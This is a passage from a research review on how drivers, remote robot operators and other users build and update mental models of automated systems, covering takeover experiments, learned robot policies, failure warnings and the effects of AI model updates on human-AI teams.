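In all these cases, experience and fresh recognition are hard to separate from other advantages, and recall plays little part. To measure how much stored memory can add, an experimenter would have to let some drivers see the traffic beforehand. For example, experienced and inexperienced drivers could sit in the same simulated car in the same traffic. Half of each group would watch the road for 30 seconds and then read for 30 seconds, while the other half would read for the whole minute. Everyone would then get the alert, see the road for four seconds, and have to report the surrounding cars and avoid an obstacle.

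| What the earlier look does | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| helps neither group, and experienced drivers lead by the same margin with or without it | experienced drivers recognise the scene afresh |
| helps experienced drivers more | practice has taught them to store traffic and retrieve it, as LT-WM theory predicts |
| helps both groups equally | ordinary memory, available without much skill |
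| helps inexperienced drivers more | experienced drivers read the scene so fast that they hardly need the memory |

The experimenter should ask drivers about other cars' speeds as well as their positions. A car that is 2.5 metres per second faster than the driver's own gains 75 metres in a 30-second break, so it may have gone from well behind the driver to well ahead. The driver's memory of its position is then useless, but the memory that it was faster is still correct. Drivers take longest to judge relative speed, and what they remember of it goes out of date slowly, so an earlier look helps most with judging it. One car should also slow down during the break, to reveal drivers who answer from memory without checking.

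*Exploring Transitional Automation with New and Old Drivers* comes close to this design. During the automated stretches, people watched a film, read a story or supervised the car's driving. Those who supervised had an up-to-date picture of the road but drove no better after the transition than the others, which counts a little against the value of stored memory. However, they watched right up to the transition, so they never had to recover the situation after a break, and the researchers measured driving, not knowledge of the traffic.

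*The effect of experience, relevance, and interruption duration on drivers' mental representation* (Baumann, Franke and Krems, 2008) examined experience together with the length of a break, as its title indicates. Lu and colleagues cite it for the finding that experienced drivers estimate the number of cars around them better than novices do. Comparing short breaks with long ones would show how memory for traffic fades, but a full test also needs drivers who never saw the traffic. None of the takeover experiments described here has all four groups with a break before the takeover, and Schnebelen and colleagues mention no such experiment in their summary of research on driving experience.

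Such an experiment would have to be large, because the important comparison is whether the earlier look helps one group more than the other. A difference between two differences has twice the standard error of a simple comparison in the same sample, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people. Testing each person repeatedly would reduce the number needed, as in Lacuna Agency's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a simulator study for the British government with 97 people and eight trials each. But Schnebelen and colleagues point out that people collide less and react sooner after several takeovers, which is why they gave each driver only one emergency. Drivers who are supposed to be absorbed in a book may also start glancing up at the road after the first alert or two.

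## Operators who step in for robots with learned policies

An operator who connects to a robot in a shop thousands of kilometres away is in much the same situation as a remote driver. She must also account for a program she cannot inspect, which moved the robot to where it is now and will take control again when she lets go.

### The job in 2026

The best-documented job of this kind is restocking drinks in the back rooms of Tokyo convenience stores. Telexistence, which makes the robot, says it handles about 1,000 drinks a day, around the clock. Its software scans the shelf for gaps, calculates where to grip a bottle and plans a path to the right place. If something unexpected in the surroundings causes a failure, the system switches to remote control. Telexistence told Microsoft, whose cloud service it uses, that its own staff can then finish the job over the internet.

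Telexistence has placed robots in more than 300 Japanese convenience stores since 2022, and the staff who step in for them work in Manila. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, which summarizes a Rest of World report, says there are around 60 of these workers, paid $250 to $315 a month. They monitor the robots and step in about 4% of the time. Human Progress reprints the opening of the same report, in which a worker whose robot has dropped a can puts on a virtual-reality headset and recovers it with joysticks. If the 4% means four drinks in a hundred, each robot would need help about 40 times a day, which would give operators a great deal of practice.

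Telexistence, however, describes separate steps for recognising, gripping and planning rather than a single learned policy. NEO, a household robot from the Californian company 1X, may come closer. On its website, quoted in The NESS (2025), 1X promises that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" for any chore it cannot do yet. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, NEO manages only very basic tasks alone, such as opening a door, and 1X employees do the rest by remote control. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* points out that 1X has not specified which functions will work without help. An employee who does a whole chore by appointment practises controlling the robot but learns little about what its program would have done.

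People take over from learned policies mid-task mainly in research laboratories, where their corrections serve as further training data. In one attempt at a peg-removal task in *AutoIntervene* (2026), control passed from the policy to the operator and back twice. Other workers only produce training data and never take over from a policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) calls one of them, Fernando Flores, a robot puppeteer. He can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

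### Why the weights do not help

Engineers usually train such a policy by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. A training program then adjusts the policy's weights (millions or billions of numbers) until the movements the policy computes from the images resemble the recorded ones. Many general-purpose policies are vision-language-action models, which also take an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the brush in the bowl".

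*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes how such a policy runs. From the current image, the policy computes a sequence of, for example, 50 small movements. The robot carries out the first 25, then the cameras take a new image and the policy computes another 50. Because each sequence is partly random, the arm may move differently in two identical scenes.

No single weight in a learned policy stands for a rule such as "keep clear of glass", and the only general way to learn what the policy will do in a scene is to run it on that scene. Researchers can partly examine how a policy works inside. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) traced how instructions affect robot policies and found that the inner layers respond to the wording, but that the wording has only a weak effect on the movements. This helps engineers, but it does not tell an operator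 where the arm will go next.

An opaque system can still be learnable if it behaves regularly. A rider doesn't need to understand a horse's brain to know that the horse shies at plastic bags. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports a large online study in which people played a game with an AI partner. Players who won more often estimated their partner's abilities more accurately, and the researchers propose that knowing the underlying technology is not enough without analysing the AI's behaviour. Better estimates may have helped players win, or winning may have improved their estimates.

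### Three things an operator can know

An operator could have schemas for the workplace and its tasks, for the robot's body and controls, and for how the policy tends to succeed and fail.

An operator's knowledge of workplaces resembles a driver's knowledge of motorways or a controller's knowledge of their sector. An operator who has seen fifty back rooms knows where the bottles belong and where a dropped can tends to roll, but not what the robot has already done. In *RoboLab* (2026), a set of 120 simulated tasks, a leading policy, π0.5, completed only 13.5% of the complex tasks but scored 0.44 for partial progress. If such a policy stops halfway through loading a washing machine, the operator can see the clothes in the drum but perhaps not whether the detergent is in. She has no memory of the earlier steps, so she needs a recording of the attempt.

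An operator's knowledge of the robot's body and controls resembles a pilot's knowledge of an aircraft. The arm has the same reach and the joysticks the same feel every day, and practice under such constant conditions has produced skill in every field researchers have studied. *AutoIntervene* hints that operators know less about the policy. Operators who switched back to the policy by hand sometimes kept control after the problem was over, in situations the policy could already handle. The researchers attribute this to the operators' judgement and the timing of the button press.

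Nobody has yet shown that operators acquire schemas for how a learned policy tends to behave. Under long-term working memory theory, they should do so only to the extent that the six conditions hold.

### Practice, speed and meaning

Experts in the earlier cases had practised consistently, on tasks that made demands on memory. Operators get the practice, but the policy is not consistent in the way that the rules of chess are. Suppose it succeeds at a task 60% of the time. An operator who watches 20 attempts will see about 12 successes, and the typical error in her estimate is

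√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

The operator therefore can't reliably tell this policy from one that succeeds 75% of the time, and she would need separate estimates for each task and each kind of object. A behavior that occurs nearly every time is much easier for her to learn. An update to the policy can also make her old observations useless.

The job may make few demands on memory. If an alarm calls the operator after the robot has dropped a can, she can see the can and doesn't need to recall which cans it usually drops. She also sees a biased sample, because she would have to see the policy's successes too to learn where it fails. If 30 of her last 40 calls involved clear bottles, she might conclude that the policy has trouble with them, even if three quarters of all the drinks come in clear bottles and the policy handles them no worse than the rest.

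Storage and retrieval should also become faster with practice. None of the robot-policy experiments described below measured whether people get faster at spotting a failing attempt, so this condition is untested.

The material must mean something to the person, and operators can misinterpret a robot's behavior without noticing. People explain failures by thinking of reasons a human would have. If a robot reaches for the wrong object, an operator may assume that it misunderstood the instruction, when the policy may have ignored the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained on images without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the image alone usually determined what to do.

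After weeks of seeing a policy do what she asks, an operator in an unchanging workplace might conclude that it follows instructions. She would discover the mistake only when one scene allowed two different tasks. Endsley warned of the same danger in experts who match a scene to the wrong schema.

### Whether the failures have a pattern

A person can organise material into a hierarchy of cues only if the material has some regularity. The constraint account of chess memory implies the same requirement. Robot policies do have some regularities. For example, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared several policies on a cheap robot arm, and their most common failure was that the arm never moved from its resting position.

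| Policy | Attempts in which the arm never moved |
|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, trained on full recordings | 96% |
| SmolVLA | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, trained on recordings without the idle start | 9% |
| ACT | 0% |
| π0.5 | 0% |

The recordings began with the arm at rest, so a policy that imitates them closely can stay at rest. Cutting the idle seconds from the training data raised Diffusion Policy from 2 successes in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. An operator would notice the problem within minutes, but the usual test during training could not reveal it. That test compares the policy's movements with recordings it has not used, and in those the human demonstrators always went on to move.

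*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video-generating model to predict how a Google robot policy would behave when the scene changed. Adding unrelated objects had the least effect, changing the background had more, and introducing a new target object had the most. Trials on real robots gave the same ranking. In many of the generated failures, the policy steered towards a familiar object when the instruction named an unfamiliar one, a pattern a person could remember as a rule. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot moved towards a banana.

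Performance also varied with the type of task and policy. In *RoboLab*, success fell as the instructions became more abstract and the tasks longer. *RoboArena* (2025) tested general-purpose policies on real robots in several laboratories. Policies that compute their movements one step after another, much as a language model produces words, did better at picking, placing and stacking, which the researchers credit to following the instructions more closely. Another family, which divides each movement into fixed bins, often did nothing. The researchers drew on reports that a language model wrote from the test data, so the finer distinctions deserve some caution.

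Corrections also suggest that a policy's failures follow a pattern. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), people corrected a policy only five to eight times per task and explained each correction in words. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, turned these into general reasons, such as that the robot should not tilt a mug while putting it down. Average progress on three real tasks was 61.0%, against 35.1% for the next-best method, and the corrections carried over to new objects and scenes. So few corrections could hardly have helped with new objects if the failures had been haphazard.

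Other failures look irregular to a human observer. According to *BEE* (2026), long tasks often depend on a few moments when an error of a few millimetres undoes everything before it. An operator watching by video may see two attempts that look identical, though one fails. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) sorts the failures of robot policies into types and proposes a minimal correction in words that leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Such a correction would probably help when the policy has picked the wrong target, which a person can see and describe, and help much less when the movement is slightly off.

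An operator could probably organise the large, frequent failures under cues such as "at the start", "unfamiliar object" and "long task". Many of the remaining failures will look random to her, and no memory skill will help with those.

### Attention and transfer

Operators should form memories as a by-product of the work. But people remember what they think about, and an operator who is picking up a can thinks about the can and her grip, not about why the policy dropped it. She may come to remember back rooms very well but the policy poorly. If Gobet is right that building general-purpose retrieval structures requires a deliberate effort to remember, she is even less likely to build one for the policy. The procedure in *OopsieRecover* suggests a remedy, because a person who has to explain each correction must think about why it was needed.

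LT-WM skill is also limited to the activity a person has practised, and policies can differ greatly even on the same robot. After training on 200 recordings, SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of its attempts and π0.5 in 73%. In attempts where the arm started to move, their success rates were almost the same, at 71% and 73%. An operator who moved from SmolVLA to π0.5 would have to unlearn her main expectation, that the arm often fails to start, but most of what she knew about later stages might still hold.

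### Learning when a machine errs

The clearest experiment on whether people can learn when an AI system fails is older and involved no robot. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played a game in which they checked objects on an assembly line. An AI system named Marvin recommended an answer for each object. The worker could accept it, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. The rule that made an object defective was random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects on their own and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

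In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong on every object with a certain combination of features, such as small circles, and on no others. One worker soon learned not to trust Marvin on small red circles. She then made several mistakes on small blue circles before she learned not to trust Marvin on those either. She did not realise until around the 45th object, after another mistake on a small red circle, that size and shape mattered and colour did not.

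Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game. On average, workers came closer to the best possible strategy as they played. They earned less when Marvin's errors followed two combinations instead of one, and when the objects had more features. The researchers then made the errors less regular.

| Chance of an error on objects that fit the pattern | Chance of an error on other objects | What happened |
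|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | workers learned when to trust Marvin |
| 85% | 0% | workers learned when to trust Marvin |
| 70% | 0% | workers learned, but often mistrusted Marvin when he was right |
| 85% | 15% | correct decisions stayed close to 50% |

The last version is the most like a real robot policy, which sometimes fails at tasks it usually manages. But the payments may explain part of the result. Accepting Marvin's answer pays only if he is right more than 80% of the time. In the last version, the average gain from accepting was

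- 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent for an object outside the pattern, and
- 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 × 16 = −13 cents for an object that fitted it.

A worker who had learned the pattern perfectly would thus have earned only a cent per object by trusting Marvin where he was reliable, compared with 4 cents in the tidy versions. A worker who pressed "compute" every time gave up very little, although the researchers would have counted many of these decisions as wrong. The experiment shows that people did not learn to use an untidy pattern when it was worth little to them. They might do better where missing a failure is about as bad as stepping in needlessly.

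The researchers also excluded the worst quarter of the workers in each version, to remove people who were not trying. Some of those workers may have tried and failed, so the published results probably overstate how well people learned. The game was also easier than an operator's job, because Marvin's objects had only a few features and workers found out after each one whether Marvin had been right.

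### Predicting real robot policies

A newer study, *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used 16 real robot tasks with real success rates instead of invented objects. It analysed the answers of 101 people who were not roboticists. The tasks, such as moving a banana from the stove to the sink, came from published evaluations of three policies. Participants saw the request and a still picture, rated their confidence that the robot would succeed, and then watched a video of one attempt. The chance that the video showed a success matched the success rate in the real evaluation, which averaged about 66%.

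Before each video, participants received some combination of four pieces of information:

- an estimate of the success rate, such as "1/5 times, or 20% of the time", which the researchers presented as the robot's own
- the most likely way of failing, also presented as the robot's estimate
- the robot's past success rate on a similar task
- the way it had failed at that similar task

All four made people feel better informed, but only the estimated success rate improved their predictions, which were then right 61.9% of the time. This measure is rough because the researchers did not ask for predictions. They counted agreement with "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task" as a prediction of success. They also counted neutral answers as predictions of failure, which probably lowered the score. The robots succeeded about 66% of the time, so anyone who agreed every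 time would have been right more often than the participants were.

The failure descriptions may still help. Between 63% and 71% of participants found them useful, and someone who expects the robot to drop a vase can get ready to catch it. Participants were asked whether the robot would fail but not how, so the study could not detect that benefit.

Participants were also too confident. When they gave the highest confidence rating, the robot's estimated success rate was only about 76% on average. But they watched each task once, in a study of about 34 minutes, and had no chance to learn how a policy tended to behave, so the results describe newcomers rather than operators with a year of experience.

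### Showing people selected examples

An operator who sees only failures would benefit from a well-chosen sample of what the policy does, which researchers on policy summaries try to provide. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a method called HIGHLIGHTS, in which a program goes through recordings of an agent and picks a fixed number of short clips around the most important moments. A moment is important if the agent's choice there had a large effect on the outcome. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the method estimates this effect from the agent's Q-values, which are its predictions of how much reward each possible action will bring.

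Using Q-values to choose important clips suits agents that learned by trial and error for a reward. A robot policy that learned purely by imitation usually has no Q-values, so someone would have to define importance another way. Operators would probably want clips near the boundary between success and failure, for example clips of the robot given the same request with a familiar object and with an unfamiliar one.

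The best choice of clips also depends on how people generalise from them. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared two methods that viewers may use. They may infer the agent's goal and expect it to pursue that goal in new situations, or they may expect it to do whatever it did in the most similar clip. In simulations, summaries designed for one method worked worse for the other. In an experiment, people generalised differently in different contexts, and matching the clips to the method they used could improve their predictions.

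Operators of imitation-trained robots are probably safer expecting the behaviour shown in the most similar clip than inferring the robot's goal. If a robot is asked to put a brush in a bowl and reaches for a banana instead, an operator who assumed it was trying to follow the request will be surprised, but one who has seen it pick up bananas twenty times and never a brush may not be.

Studies of this kind are still small. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports two user studies, with 20 and 21 participants, and warns that a summary of each agent's most likely actions can mislead people about what several agents will do together.

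### Letting the robot give the warning

If operators learn only slowly and imperfectly how a policy behaves, the robot might alert them when it is likely to fail, rather than leave them to predict failures. The restocking robots in Tokyo already switch to remote control after a failure, and researchers are working on earlier warnings.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two signals. One measures how much the current camera image differs from images the policy handled before. The other measures how widely the policy's possible movement sequences vary, since wide variation suggests that the training data did not make clear what to do. The method sets its alarm threshold from a small number of successful attempts, so that successful attempts seldom trigger the alarm. It requires no examples of failure, which are dangerous to collect on a real robot.

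Such a warning may not catch every failure. The arm's resting position appears in every recording, so if the arm never leaves it, the policy may compute "stay still" without any scatter. A simple timer would catch that failure. The method is better suited to the unfamiliar brush, because the image itself is unusual.

Alarms for rare events also have a problem that no operator's skill removes. Suppose that 4 of 100 attempts fail, and that a warning system catches 90% of the failures but also sounds in 5% of the successful attempts. The operator then gets

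- 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 correct alarms and
- 96 × 0.05 = 4.8 false ones.

More than half of the alarms are false, although the system looks accurate. Operators might then mistake real alarms for false ones, like the drivers in Liang and colleagues' review. An operator who knows the policy's habits could tell at a glance which alarms are real. This matters because unnecessary interventions can spoil attempts that would have succeeded, according to work cited in *Body and Soul* (2026).

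Methods for predicting a policy's overall success rate are more advanced than methods for predicting whether a single attempt will succeed. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a model forecast the success rates of six policies from 540 attempts, and its forecasts correlated closely with the real rates (r = 0.983). An operator can't tell from such a forecast which attempts will fail. If a policy succeeds 60% of the time, a forecast of 60% is correct for the policy, but an operator who expects every attempt to succeed will still be wrong on 40 of every 100.

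Robots could also announce what they are about to do. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025), one model produces the next movement and a sentence describing it, and producing both also improved the predicted movements. But Jiang and colleagues found that a policy can represent an instruction internally without acting on it, and a spoken announcement might likewise differ from what the arm does. Some policies generate a short video of the expected future. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) examined whether such a video reveals a coming mistake, but two AI models replaced the planned human annotators, and their labels were too unreliable to support a conclusion.

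*Body and Soul* goes further and lets a vision-language model decide when to step in. The model lets the policy run unless a step stalls or the arm heads for the wrong object. When that happens, it first rewords the instruction, and takes over for a limited time only if rewording does not help. If systems like this work well, they will handle the failures that are easiest to recognise and leave the rest to people. Operators would then practise less on regular failures and meet more of the ones that are hard to organise in memory.

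### What nobody has measured over months

None of these experiments followed robot operators over months. Sheidlower and colleagues say it is unclear whether people's confidence comes to match a robot's true performance over time, particularly in tasks the robot repeats. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors. It is therefore reasonable to conjecture either that operators develop schemas for a policy or that they do not.

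This could be tested directly with existing technology. Every month, experimenters could show operators the first five seconds of recorded attempts by the policy they work with, half of which ended in failure, and ask whether each attempt would fail, and how. Other operators, equally experienced with the same robot and the same shops but with a different policy, would judge the same clips. Since both groups would know the workplace and the robot's body, if the first group did better, the difference would have to come from knowing the policy. Experimenters could also run the robot's own warning system on the clips to see whether the operators' judgments add anything to it.

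## People whose AI partner is updated

In a policy update, engineers replace the robot's learned policy with a retrained version that may behave differently. An expectation the operator has relied on for weeks can suddenly be wrong, and she sees little sign of it because the shelves, the robot's arm and the joysticks haven't changed.

### A more accurate Marvin

Bansal and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and a shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They used the assembly-line game in which workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong. Workers judged 150 objects. At first Marvin was right 80% of the time, with errors that followed a pattern workers could learn. At the 75th object, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%.

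The researchers compared workers whose Marvin stayed the same with workers who got a compatible or an incompatible update. After a compatible update, Marvin made no errors on objects it used to get right, while an incompatible update introduced errors where workers had learned to trust it. Compatible updates improved the team's performance, but incompatible ones made it worse, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Workers learned the original pattern and levelled off, did worse after the update, and then levelled off again.

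An invented example shows how a better adviser can cost a worker money. As in the earlier Marvin game, accepting a right answer earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one costs 16. The old Marvin is wrong on 20 of 100 objects, and the worker has learned to press "compute" on exactly those.

| Version | Errors on the 20 objects he used to get wrong | Errors on the 80 he used to get right | Earnings with old habits | Earnings after relearning |
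|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Marvin | 20 | 0 | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update | 15 | 0 | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Incompatible update | 5 | 10 | $1.20 | $3.40 |

Marvin is right 85% of the time after either update. A worker who doesn't notice the change loses nothing if the update is compatible, but if it is incompatible, she accepts ten wrong answers and loses almost two thirds of her earnings.

Engineers often retrain a system on more data, but this does not prevent such errors. Bansal and colleagues simulated updates in three real, high-stakes domains. They measured compatibility as the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also got right. More data made the predictions more accurate, but compatibility could be surprisingly low.

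### A penalty for new errors

Bansal and colleagues proposed changing how engineers train the new version. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its loss L, a measure of how wrong its answers are on examples with known correct answers. They added a second term:

penalised loss = L + λ × D

For each example, D equals L if the old version got it right, and zero if it did not. An error that the old version also made therefore counts once, and a new error counts 1 + λ times, where λ (lambda) is a number the engineers choose.

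If L counts errors, the incompatible update in the table has a penalised loss of 15 + 10λ, because 10 of its 15 errors are new. Another candidate is right 82% of the time, but all 18 of its errors are old, so its loss is 18 for any λ. Ordinary training (λ = 0) selects the 85% version. When λ exceeds 0.3, the 82% version has the lower loss. Its users get three points less accuracy, but the errors are in places where they already expect them.

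*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, reasoning that people who have seen different cases have learned to trust the system in different situations. In one dataset, the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility improved by about 4% for some users and 60% for others. These "users" were categories in the data, such as husbands or unmarried people, so the results don't show how real people adapt.

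The penalty would be harder to apply to a robot policy. Marvin is either right or wrong about an object, but a policy that succeeds at a task 60% of the time has no fixed answer for the new version to preserve. Engineers would first have to run the old policy repeatedly in each kind of scene to learn where operators had good reason to trust it.

### Old and new behaviour under one cue

Nothing in LT-WM theory suggests that an update erases the operator's old expectation. An operator who has learned that the robot drops clear bottles will still think of dropping when she sees one. She will link what she learns about the new version to the same cue, so the old and new associations should compete, as successive rows of digits did for the two runners.

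Recency helps an air traffic controller recall a flight's current altitude. It helps less with an expectation built from many observations, since one success with the new policy hardly counts against twenty remembered failures. A version number or a differently coloured frame on the operator's screen might help operators tell the versions apart. An experimenter could test whether the old expectation survives by giving workers the old Marvin back after they have adapted to the new one. If they return to their earlier level of performance much faster than they first reached it, they had kept the old expectation.

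Operators may find it harder to discover errors that an update has fixed than errors it has introduced. An operator who trusts the new policy where it has become worse will soon see it fail. But if she always steps in before the robot touches a clear bottle, she will never find out that the new policy can handle it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on experiments with language models, describes the same difficulty. When a new model improves on tasks that users have learned to avoid, an experiment may not show the improvement until users change their habits, so results from the first few interactions may not represent the long-term effect.

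### How well people keep up with a changing system

People learn how a system behaves while it stays the same. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants gradually got better at requesting a new translation only when the first one contained a harmful error. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Gershon, Haus and colleagues (2025) followed 14 drivers during their first month with Tesla's Autopilot, which reminds inattentive drivers to watch the road. The drivers learned the sequence of reminders and found gaps in which they could do other things. An update to the reminders could make those gaps dangerous.

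Habits with chatbots seem to form early and change little. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found only small changes over time in five dimensions of behaviour among users of Bing Copilot and another chatbot service, and suggests that people need active help to break out of habits as the technology changes. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that people who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions later used it 29% of the time, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for differences between users, though some of these people are no doubt polite everywhere.

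A change of model may weaken these habits. The same paper followed 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then chose to try GPT-4. Their last few requests to GPT-3.5 were very similar to each other, but their first requests to GPT-4 differed from these about as much as a beginner's requests differ from one another. The researchers suggest that a new model can lead people to start exploring again. But these people knew they had switched, and had chosen to. They may also have used GPT-4 for other tasks, and the researchers found that people phrase requests differently for different tasks. The wording of the requests also doesn't show whether people knew where the new model would fail.

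People are less able to adapt to a change they don't know about. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots every day for a month. On day 15, the French company Mistral renamed its chatbot's private mode, and a day later a separate "Think" option disappeared. From that day on, the chatbot gave lower scores and was less confident. For five of the eight quantities tracked, every daily value after the change fell outside the earlier range. The researchers could see this because they asked the same questions daily, which ordinary users don't do. Mistral's release notes had announced that it was moving accounts to a new version in phases, but the interface did not show which model it was using.

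Some drivers run such a test. In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, which steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, described how they handle new releases. One tried each update on the same sections of road. If it did something really bad a few times on one of them, he stopped using it there until the next release. Another saw little point in using the system daily on familiar roads between updates, because it would behave the same way. These drivers treat their knowledge of the system as out of date after an update, and a familiar road makes it easy to compare old and new behaviour. Volunteers for a test version are probably keener and better informed than most drivers, though.

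Frequent updates make research harder too. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews with 17 users of the same Tesla system. The researchers stopped recruiting partly because participants recruited over several more months would have been describing different software.

*Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates* (Kim, 2024) examined what drivers understand of driver-assistance systems after a remote update. Drivers understood a new system better where its features matched those of the previous one, and had difficulty where the two were inconsistent. Experience with an updated collision-warning system made drivers more confident in their understanding without improving it. Experience with an updated system that helps control the car improved their understanding but did not necessarily make them more confident.

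None of these studies measured how long people take to notice that a system's limits have changed. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) calls for long-term tests that change a vehicle's abilities partway through and measure whether drivers recognise the new limits. It also recommends that researchers record which software version was running, so that they can trace a loss of readiness to its cause.

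### Judging whether an update helped

The closest experiment to a robot-policy update used a simulated agent. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (*Assessing Policy Updates*, 2025) analysed the choices of 280 people who trained an agent to collect coloured balls on a grid and avoid lava. Participants first learned the scoring rules and played the game themselves. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and marked the moves they would have made differently. A program then picked, from a small set of ready-made policies, the one that agreed best with all their corrections. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

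One group got only a notice that the agent had been updated. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

| Result | Same board | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates judged correctly, by average score on 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
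| Helpful updates judged correctly, on the corrected board only | 89.8% | 77.7% |

On the familiar board, most people accepted a harmful update even though they could see both policies at work. Their corrections had often improved play on that board, and they took this as evidence that the agent had improved in general. In the group that got only a notice, where every update took effect automatically, 65% of updates raised the agent's average score. It was reasonable to expect an improvement, but this expectation made people miss the harmful updates.

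The board with the largest difference is only one example, and the policy that is worse overall may do better on it, which could explain some of the remaining errors. Participants were not experts with months of experience. They spent about 25 minutes with each agent, so they had few old expectations to give up. The experiment shows what helps people evaluate an update, but not how long established expectations persist.

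### Ten encounters between updates

How much practice would an operator get with one type of failure before it might change? The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose she handles 100 takeovers per shift, the failure makes up 1% of them, and engineers update the policy every 10 shifts. Between updates she meets it about

100 × 0.01 × 10 = 10 times.

She also has to learn the pattern before she can use it. If three encounters are enough, she benefits from knowing it in the remaining seven. The table varies one number at a time.

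| Takeovers per shift | Share of this failure | Shifts between updates | Encounters between updates | Left after the first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 40 | 1% | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 5% | 10 | 50 | 47 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 57 |

These are averages. If the failures occur independently, an operator who expects four encounters between updates will have fewer than three in about a quarter of those periods. An operator who expects one encounter will have none in more than a third of them.

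The memorists SF and DD each trained for well over 200 hours. If a takeover lasts one minute, ten encounters give an operator ten minutes of practice, and all 1,000 takeovers between two updates give about 17 hours. That is too little time to build anything like SF and DD's retrieval structures for a single version of a policy.

But she may not need one, because it's much easier to learn that clear bottles slip than to code random digits at one per second. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, Marvin made about 15 errors before the update, when it was right 80% of the time, and about 11 after it, when it was right 85% of the time. That was enough for performance to level off both times. Ten encounters may likewise be enough to learn a simple, regular failure. However, Marvin's errors came one after another within a session, whereas an operator might see such a failure once per shift, among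 99 takeovers of other kinds.

Evidence from driver assistance suggests that people learn a system slowly from use alone. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models of ADAS Technology* tested new owners after six months of using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They understood it better than people with minimal training but less well than people with thorough training.

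### What the remedies cost

Engineers can preserve familiar behaviour, for example by penalising new errors, but the updated policy will then be somewhat less accurate than it could be. They also need to know what operators have come to expect. If operators have learned little about the old policy, preserving its behaviour does little to help them.

Carmakers are moving to fewer, larger updates and to staged release, in which a small group of cars gets each update first, according to Motor1's *Automakers Are Quietly Halting Weekly OTA Updates*. Fewer updates would give robot operators more encounters with each version, but each update would probably change more. With staged release, the first operators to get a new version could collect its failures and brief the others, but different shops would run different versions in the meantime. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley,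 2025) describes a doctor who works at two hospitals and gets different diagnoses for the same symptoms because each hospital has updated its copy of the system separately. An operator who serves twenty shops could easily apply what she learned about one version to another.

Release notes take little effort to produce but are easy to write badly. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for a user's inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system, and points out that the newer answer is not necessarily the right one. A note saying that the policy has improved doesn't tell an operator when to step in, and it may change how she works with the robot. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gave people the same language model with different descriptions. People who read an exaggerated description gave the model more direct orders, while those who read a modest one worked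 with it more collaboratively, but both groups did equally well on the tasks.

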